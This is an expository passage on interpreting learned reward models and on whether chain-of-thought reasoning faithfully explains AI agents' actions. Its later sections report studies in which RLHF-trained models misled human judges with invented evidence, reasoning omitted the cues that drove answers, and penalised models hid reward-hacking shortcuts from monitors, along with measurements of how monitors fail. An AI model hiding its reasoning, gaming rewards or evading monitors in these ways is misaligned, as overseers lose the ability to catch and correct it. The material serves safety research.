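Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar confusion in a small gridworld. An agent earned a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal square, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. They trained a network to predict this reward from pictures of the grid before and after each move. They used the true rewards rather than human comparisons, which should make the task easier.

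Gradient saliency maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture. This was odd, because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so only the first picture shows where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 1 when it could see no goal and 0 otherwise. They tested this with pictures they made by hand:

- With the goal removed altogether, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing.
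- With a second goal in the other corner, the output was close to 0 when the agent reached the first one.
- With many goals, the output was a large negative number.

They then trained policies in a grid that always had two goals. The learned reward was wrong there, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 for every other move. Yet these policies did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal was still the best option. The same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, since the agent would head for that object.

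Saliency maps of a reward model can show what changes its output, but not whether the change affects the policy. Multiplying every reward by a thousand doesn't change which policy is best, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change the policy a great deal, even when the two rewards are almost equal.

The same difficulty appeared in Atari games. In Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the agent earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the learned reward relied on the ball. Hiding the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but a policy trained on the noisy reward still reached a return of 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

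### Rewriting a reward in a simpler form

Since many rewards lead to the same behaviour, Jenner and Gleave look for the most readable one. They use *potential shaping*, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for a move from s to s′ into

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, these additions cancel out except for the one at the start, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

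Shaping can make a simple reward hard to recognise. In the grid with a firm floor, suppose Φ is the value of each cell, with 0 for the two exits:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right from D | 0 | 0 |
| Up from D | 0 | −0.154 |
| Down from E, into the pit | −1 | −1.9 |
| Down from F, into the goal | 1 | 0 |

The shaped reward penalises mistakes and gives no reward for reaching the goal, but it leads to the same best policy. Someone who read the shaped reward would have trouble working out the robot's task from it.

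Jenner and Gleave reverse this process. They search for the Φ that makes the rewards as sparse as possible, with most close to zero, or as smooth as possible from one step to the next. They tested the search on a 10-by-10 grid where they had disguised a simple reward by shaping, and it recovered a reward close to the original.

Shaping worked less well on rewards learned from simulated preference comparisons. In the grids, these rewards remained noisy and hard to read, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise reflects real errors in the learned reward, since shaping could not remove it. They also warn that shaping can make learning easier or harder, so two rewards with the same best policy may still produce different agents in practice.

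For a chatbot that receives one score per response, shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, so this method has little to simplify. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories (2024)* notes that one can instead learn the reward as a decision tree from the start, but that this can reduce performance.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model for text can score any response, so researchers can explore it directly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of a word, and each model's vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

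Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One ranked words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" above "love", and its lowest-scoring answers were mostly code fragments. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness had more influence on the first model, while training for helpfulness had more influence on the second.

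The comparison between the reward models and people used 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts, made by 12,515 visitors to a website. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 when they order every pair the same way and 0 when they agree on half. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two models therefore agreed on about 78% of pairs on average, and a model and the visitors on about 65%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

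Some differences are worrying. For example, visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of more than 7,000 items, while the average rank across the models was 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear often in the harmful responses that people reject, so a reward model learns to give those words low scores. The website's unrepresentative sample of visitors hardly explains a gap this large.

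The models' scores also depended on the wording of the question. When it asked for the best thing ever, nine of the ten models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst, the pattern reversed in five of them. For "best", all ten models gave higher scores to more common words, which might have come from the language models they were built on. But common words also tend to be positive, and once the researchers controlled for this, the effect was significant in only two models. For "worst", the same control raised the number of models with a significant effect from seven to eight.

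Like blurred Atari frames, the inputs behind these rankings may be unlike anything in training, because people rarely compare one-word answers and almost never compare pieces of code. A policy that stays close to its original language model would never produce most of these inputs. The low scores for words naming minority groups matter more, because those words occur in ordinary responses.

### Giving the features names

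*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) adds four human-readable features of each response to the reward model's inputs: its length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how similar in meaning it is to the prompt. The paper uses HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 comparisons from Anthropic. Given only the text, the best of ten models ranked the response people preferred higher in 72% of pairs.

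| Input | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four | 83% |

The source of this improvement is unclear. Chosen responses were on average only 16 characters longer than rejected ones (956 against 940), and the two groups had almost identical refusal rates and similarity to the prompt. Oprea and Bâra think the features help in combination, which is possible, but they give no error ranges for the results. The small difference in length is still useful, because it means the dataset contains many comparisons in which the chosen response is shorter. This gives a reward model trained on it at least some evidence for separating length from quality.

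Naming the features in advance limits what researchers can find. Since 2024, several groups have instead used sparse autoencoders to extract features from a network's activations. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looks for the features that most raise or lower the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. *SAFER (2025)* finds features related to safety and uses them to corrupt or clean the preference data.

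Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model. Their design, SARM, cuts off a language model halfway through and converts its activations at the end of the response into features. The score is then a weighted sum:

score = Σ zᵢwᵢ, summing over all features i

where zᵢ is how active a feature is and wᵢ is its weight. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. Another language model, GPT-4o, labels each feature after reading passages that activate it:

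| Label | Weight | One passage that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A remark that a method makes a program easier to maintain |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | A statement that online services steal credit card details for a fee |

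The weighted sum equals the score exactly, so it is faithful in a way that saliency maps are not. The feature labels are less certain, because inviting more questions is polite but has little to do with ethics, and advice to live frugally is not derogatory. The "ethical" feature might respond partly to polite endings, so a policy could get extra reward by adding one to every response.

The researchers tested whether the features give control over the scores by multiplying the weight of the feature most closely linked to safety. The scores of good responses to safety-related prompts rose clearly, and other scores barely changed. Changing a weight can only affect responses in which the feature is active, so the experiment shows that this feature is active mostly where intended, but not what in those responses activates it.

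Making the reward model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model trained from a similar language model. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. *SparseRM (2025)* builds small reward models in a similar way, by training a single layer on the directions that an autoencoder links to human preferences.

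### Testing an explanation by rewriting the response

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, explain existing reward models in plain sentences and test each sentence by experiment:

1. A language model, the explainer, reads a prompt and two responses with different scores. It proposes reasons for the difference, such as that the better-scoring response breaks a process into steps.
2. Another language model adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
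3. The reward model scores both rewrites. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
4. The researchers train the explainer to favour explanations like those that passed over those that failed.

The test used three reward models, with 300 new pairs of responses for each. The table gives the results for an explainer with 4 billion parameters. "Predicted" means the explanation was enough to work out which response had scored higher.

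| Reward model | Passed both edits, GPT-4o | Passed both edits, trained explainer | Predicted, GPT-4o | Predicted, trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 48.4% | 74.6% | 91.6% |
| Skywork | 35.0% | 41.4% | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 42.9% | 76.9% | 86.8% |

The trained explainer is better on both measures. Its explanations nearly always point to the right response, but fewer than half pass both edits. A behaviour can distinguish the higher-scoring response without causing its higher score, just as the opponent's paddle in Pong indicates where the ball is. Measuring only prediction would have made these explanations look much more faithful than they are.

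When a language model edits a response to make it friendlier, it may also make it longer or smoother, and the score may rise for that reason. A failed edit may be due to a clumsy rewrite rather than a wrong explanation.

He and colleagues then used the explainer to look for bad habits. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, they identified six behaviours that might raise the score without improving the answer, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details and adding precise-sounding uncertainty ranges. They inserted such behaviours into responses that people had rejected, checked that the chosen responses were still better, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. As a control, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on a test of responses designed to exploit reward models:

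| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data accounts for most of the improvement in every case, and the explanations account for roughly 30% to 40%. For Skywork, the explanations added only 0.4 points. On a test of general ability, the targeted data raised FsfairX's score slightly and lowered the other two models' scores by 1.3 and 0.4 points.

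### What people's choices reward

A reward model may give high scores to the wrong things because it accurately learned the preferences in its data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) therefore apply sparse autoencoders to the preference data itself. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. For example, if the two responses in each pair never differ in politeness, the choices can't show whether people value it.

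Across the seven datasets in the study, a small number of readable features explained most of what could be predicted about people's choices. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports a similar result for six datasets, where 5 to 10 concepts, such as having several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the signal. A person can read such a short list before training starts and decide whether the policy should have these qualities.

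Users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, and often in favour of toxic responses. Movva and colleagues changed the labels of the harmful examples, which improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. Because the fault was in the users' judgements, even a perfectly accurate reward model would have learned it.

### Removing a behaviour from the training data

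A list of features describes a whole dataset, but someone who has found a bad response may want to know which examples led to it. The most direct test is to remove some examples, retrain and see what changes. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues did this for ordinary agents in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023). They trained policies without particular trajectories and attributed any change in behaviour to their absence.

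Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, adapt the idea to agents with two goals. In one task, a simulated two-legged robot has to run fast and save energy, and the user sets how much each goal counts. (These "user preferences" are weights, not human comparisons.) The researchers record 25 episodes from a trained agent, cut them into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, and use a clustering algorithm to group similar pieces. Then they train one new policy to imitate all the pieces and others that each leave out one group. With equal weights on the two goals, the results were:

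| Pieces used for training | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

A policy trained without the group 0 videos ran faster and used more energy, which makes sense because the robot took small, slow hops in them. Leaving out group 2, which showed longer, faster strides, had the opposite effect. The paper's discussion reverses the group 0 result, but its table is clear. When speed counted for three quarters, leaving out any one of six groups changed either result by less than 5%.

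Results are harder to interpret when performance falls on both goals. In another task, a four-legged robot had to travel in two directions at once, and leaving out one group reduced both distances by about 13%. That group contained fast diagonal movement, which would explain the drop, but a policy with fewer examples might do worse whatever the missing ones showed. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen pieces would have helped to separate these explanations.

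The recordings also show the finished agent, not the experience it learned from. TREX therefore shows which behaviours are needed to copy the agent, and the copy is imperfect. With equal weights, it was about 10% slower than the original.

### Finding the comparisons behind a response

Retraining a large language model for every suspicious comparison would take far too much computation. Liu and colleagues' method, XRLHF, instead looks for comparisons whose features in the reward model resemble those of the bad response. A reward model's last layer scores a response by taking a weighted sum of its features φ, which give the response a position in feature space. A comparison's position is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Training makes the weighted sum of these differences large, so a response that lies close to them, or is a mixture of them, should get a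 high score.

Suppose there are two features, flattery and detail, with weights of 2 and 1. A bad response has features (0.6, 0.4) and therefore a score of 1.6. In comparison A, the chosen response was more flattering, with a difference of (1, 0). In comparison B, it was more detailed, with a difference of (0, 1). XRLHF works as follows:

1. It ranks all the comparisons by their distance from the bad response. A is closer than B.
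2. It adds them to a set one at a time, until some weighted average of the set equals the bad response. A alone is not enough, but 60% of A and 40% of B gives (0.6, 0.4).
3. It reports the set and the percentages as the explanation.

If no mixture of comparisons matches the response exactly, the method explains the nearest point that some mixture can reach.

This account has a gap, because it explains the score of one response by differences between pairs of responses. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the same comparisons fit a score of 1.6 or 101.6 for the bad response. It might be better to ask why the bad response scored higher than some alternative response to the same prompt.

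Liu and colleagues also act on the explanation by *unlearning* the comparisons. They train the reward model in reverse, so that it assigns a lower probability to these human choices. If this continues for too long, the reward model will score the response that people rejected above the one they chose. They then train the policy further on the prompts that had bad responses, with a penalty for changing its responses to the others.

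They tested this with 500 extra prompts per task, using a separate reward model and a threshold based on human evaluation to pick out the bad responses. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies, on new prompts, to the language model before RLHF:

| Task | Language model | Ordinary RLHF | With XRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.0% | 78.5% |
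| Dialogue | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | Llama 2, 7 billion | 68.4% | 72.5% |

On the prompts that originally had bad responses, the new policies beat the old ones in 69% to 81% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are faithful. The result does show that the whole procedure works, and GPT-4's agreement makes it unlikely that the policies merely exploited the reward model that had picked out the bad responses. But the new policies also had extra training on these same prompts, and the main experiments have no control that unlearned randomly chosen comparisons. RICE's control with random states showed how much of such a gain can come from extra training alone, and XRLHF needs a similar test.

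### One score for people who disagree

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates the problems with RLHF that better methods might solve from fundamental ones. It put the difficulty of evaluating reward models in the first group, and evaluation has since become easier. Developers can now list the main qualities that a dataset rewards and test a reward model for a suspected bias by rewriting responses, without training a policy. They have made less progress in preventing exploitation of flaws in the reward. Even after targeted training, the three reward models that He and colleagues studied still made the wrong choice in more than a fifth of the tests designed to exploit them.

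A fundamental problem on their list is that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. Suppose half of the people comparing responses always want a chatbot to refuse a certain request, and the other half always want it to answer. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the two responses equal scores, as it would if nobody cared which one they got, so we cannot distinguish the two cases by explaining the reward model's output.

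The data still contains this information if it records who made each choice. On one dataset, Movva and colleagues learned separate weights for each person for the more subjective features, and these predicted people's choices better than shared weights did. A developer could use such weights to give different users different chatbots, but if everyone uses the same chatbot, someone still has to decide whose weights count.

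## Can an agent trained on human approval explain itself truthfully?

Unlike an Atari agent, a language-model agent can comment on its actions. It usually writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it acts, and a user can ask it afterwards why it acted as it did. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model writes out its reasoning because it can do only so much computation in one step. On a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses that as input to the next step.

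A chain of thought can help a model reach an answer and still leave out what decided it. Many researchers nevertheless read it as an explanation because it helps produce the answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

### What training rewards

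Suppose an agent books hotels and always takes the first one in the search results. When the user asks why, it replies that the hotel is close to the station. The user is happy with the room, and the agent gets its reward. It would have received the same reward if it had given the true reason, so the reward doesn't train it to explain itself truthfully. If the user also rates the reply, the false reason may earn a higher reward, because "it was first on the list" sounds careless.

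*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about chains of thought. Training shapes the reasoning to help produce outputs with a high reward. It may not preserve other information, even if a *monitor* (a person or program that reads the reasoning to catch bad behaviour) needs it. For example, developers often reward short reasoning to save computation. When Anwar and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, its score for complete and readable reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on one set of science questions.

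*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the task is worth 10, the penalty is 20, the monitor catches three violations in ten, and the agent can't complete the task without breaking the rule. Breaking it then earns 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4 on average, while respecting it earns nothing. Baum argues that such a reward can also favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent reasons towards a convenient conclusion, even if the reward doesn't score the reasoning. We can't infer from this argument about incentives how often real training has this effect.

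RLHF adds the problem that people reward what persuades them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much approval and correctness can differ. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

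For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on votes from the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after | Rise in wrong outputs accepted (points) |
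|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 |

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after RLHF. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a harder set of questions can't explain the rise. According to the judges' feedback, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and arguments with subtle fallacies.

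Both models had only 7 billion parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to the systems of 2026, and people with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But the same incentive exists wherever people reward work that they can't fully check. Much of the later research is about whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer is any more reliable than the arguments it presents to people.

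### A cue that changes the answer

The usual test of a chain of thought plants a cause and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, with an added cue that points to a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. If the model switches to C, the researchers assume that the cue caused the switch.
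4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

Anthropic used this test in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When reinforcement learning made models exploit such cues more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

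Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. Five of the cues consisted of added text, and these produced 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the cue openly. It found that 69.7% did, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used had almost no relation to its score. A second method counted certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models:

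| What the cue claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
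| It comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result for the professor's opinion depends heavily on the definition used. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only slightly more than half openly relied on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the opinion, set it aside and then find another argument for the professor's answer, so the stricter count is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what caused the answer.

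The rates also depend on the details of the test, so a percentage from one set of cues can't be carried over to another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the cues in the new study were more explicit, the criteria were looser and the model may have changed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) also finds that the result depends on where and how the cue appears. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

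Some of the apparent omissions may not be real, because a model that is unsure of its answer can pick the cued option by chance. Young's sixth cue only reordered the options, and it produced 186 switches to the intended answer. If chance produces about that many switches for every cue, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 in the first row, and in those cases a chain of thought that leaves out the cue is accurate.

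Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, which seems too strong. The prompt asked for one option, so a short reply that doesn't mention the cue isn't necessarily misleading. But the gap means the final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning behind it.

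Some researchers think the test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue, and *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* also disputes the pessimistic reading. For comparison, a student who hears a professor's answer to a problem may rework the problem, find a real argument for that answer and write down only the argument. The argument may accurately record the student's steps, though it leaves out what prompted them. But the omission matters a great deal if the student would have been swayed towards whatever answer the professor gave.

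### Tasks that are too hard without writing

A model can follow the remark about the professor without writing anything, so the remark has no particular reason to appear in its reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) tested clues that take work to understand. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used maths questions with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts without help. It then added one of 131 clues, some of which were puzzles themselves. If the model then got the question right, it must have used the clue.

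Some clues were too complex for the models to work out without a chain of thought. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The chain of thought contains a false story that the model saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, followed by the step of adding 7 to get 23. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because every step of the calculation is visible. By the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR's result is good evidence that hard reasoning leaves visible traces, but not that a model gives a true account of where its information came from.

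Visible traces may be enough for a monitor. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the question and another model's reasoning, but not the clue, and had it judge whether that model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one. Even rates this good would produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour were rare. Among 10,000 runs of which 10 used a clue, the detector would catch about 10 and raise about 380 false alarms. METR also had to prompt the models in an unnatural way to make them use the clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

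*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adds the qualification in its title. A model may also write many steps that its answer doesn't need. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether each written step was necessary for the answer in 16 models. In most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. The answers of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason using reinforcement learning, depended much more on the steps. So rewarding correct answers can make a model rely on what it writes, although it doesn't require the model to give honest reasons.

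All this depends on how much reasoning a model can do before it has to write. In September 2026, news reports suggested that OpenAI's new model, Astra, does less of its reasoning in visible text. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes concern about a reported technique, *recurrent depth*, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next word. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied worked in a similar way, and they had to look for its plans in the activations because it produced no text. METR's result covers fewer tasks as models become able to do more internally.

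OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report on this interpretability. The paper has authors from several competing laboratories and calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

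### Training the reasoning itself

If a model's chain of thought reveals that it is cheating, penalising that reasoning seems an obvious remedy. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

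Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of a training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

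If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. On that assumption, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone tracking only the vocabulary would have thought the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. These were two small runs, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

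*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers, and not the reasoning itself, can make a small model's reasoning more useful to a monitor, although longer responses and harder problems during training reduced the benefit.

Anwar and colleagues train the reasoning directly, but without telling the model what a monitor would object to. They reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For each task, the model writes several chains of thought, each with an output. Apart from a correction for the length of the output, the score is

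score = log P(output | its own reasoning) − log (average of P(output | each reasoning))

Suppose a coding agent fixes a program properly half the time and takes a shortcut the other half. If its reasoning always makes clear which it will do, the output has probability 1 given that reasoning and 0.5 averaged over all its chains of thought, so the score is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the same vague reasoning comes before both, both probabilities are 0.5 and the score is 0. A second term penalises the agent for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, so it can't easily raise its score by giving old phrases new meanings.

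They tested this on a coding model whose reasoning had become uninformative after training against a monitor:

| Further training | Faulty solutions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New score, no limit on changes | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New score, with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Training the model only to write reasoning of about the same length raised the first figure to just 3.9%, so most of the gain did not come from longer text. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the faulty solutions.

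A high score also doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are true. If the hotel agent writes "I'll book the Grand because it's near the station" and then books the Grand, its reasoning predicts the booking perfectly, even if it chose the Grand because it was first on the list.

### Checking an account from outside

The simplest way to check the hotel agent's story is to change the facts it mentions, and then the facts it doesn't:

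| Change to the search results | If distance decides | If list order decides |
|---|---|---|
| Another hotel is now closest to the station | Books that hotel | Books the first hotel |
| Same hotels in reverse order | Books the same hotel | Books the new first hotel |

The cue test and moving the tunnel in Breakout both work this way. The method needs no access to the network, but someone has to think of list order as a possible cause before they can test it. Changing one fact may also have no effect if the agent has another sufficient reason for its choice, such as the hotel's price, just as removing one of two chess pieces that guard the same square leaves the square guarded.

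Researchers can also edit the chain of thought and let the model continue from there. Lanham and colleagues, whose 2023 study Young summarises, cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded them. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a sentence into the reasoning that tells the model to leave an expected item out of its answer, for example to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted the name. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this. Because the researchers inserted a cause of the answer themselves, they can compare the model's account with it directly.

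A chain of thought can also state a model's reasons openly and still mislead a monitor that doesn't know what the task was. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to a source they were given to work from. In 65.1% of one set of cases, a Claude Sonnet model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without comment. Claude's reasoning may be a true account of its decision, and it looks responsible, but a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction can't tell that the model replaced the task with a different one.

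Researchers can check an agent's explanation against its activations instead of relying on its words. If a probe can locate the distance to the station in the hotel agent's network, researchers can alter that information and see whether the booking changes, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese in the maze. Detecting dishonesty in general is harder. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The probe did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that had emerged from ordinary RLHF. The RLHF models may never have represented their wrong answers as wrong, in which case the probe had no hidden knowledge to find.
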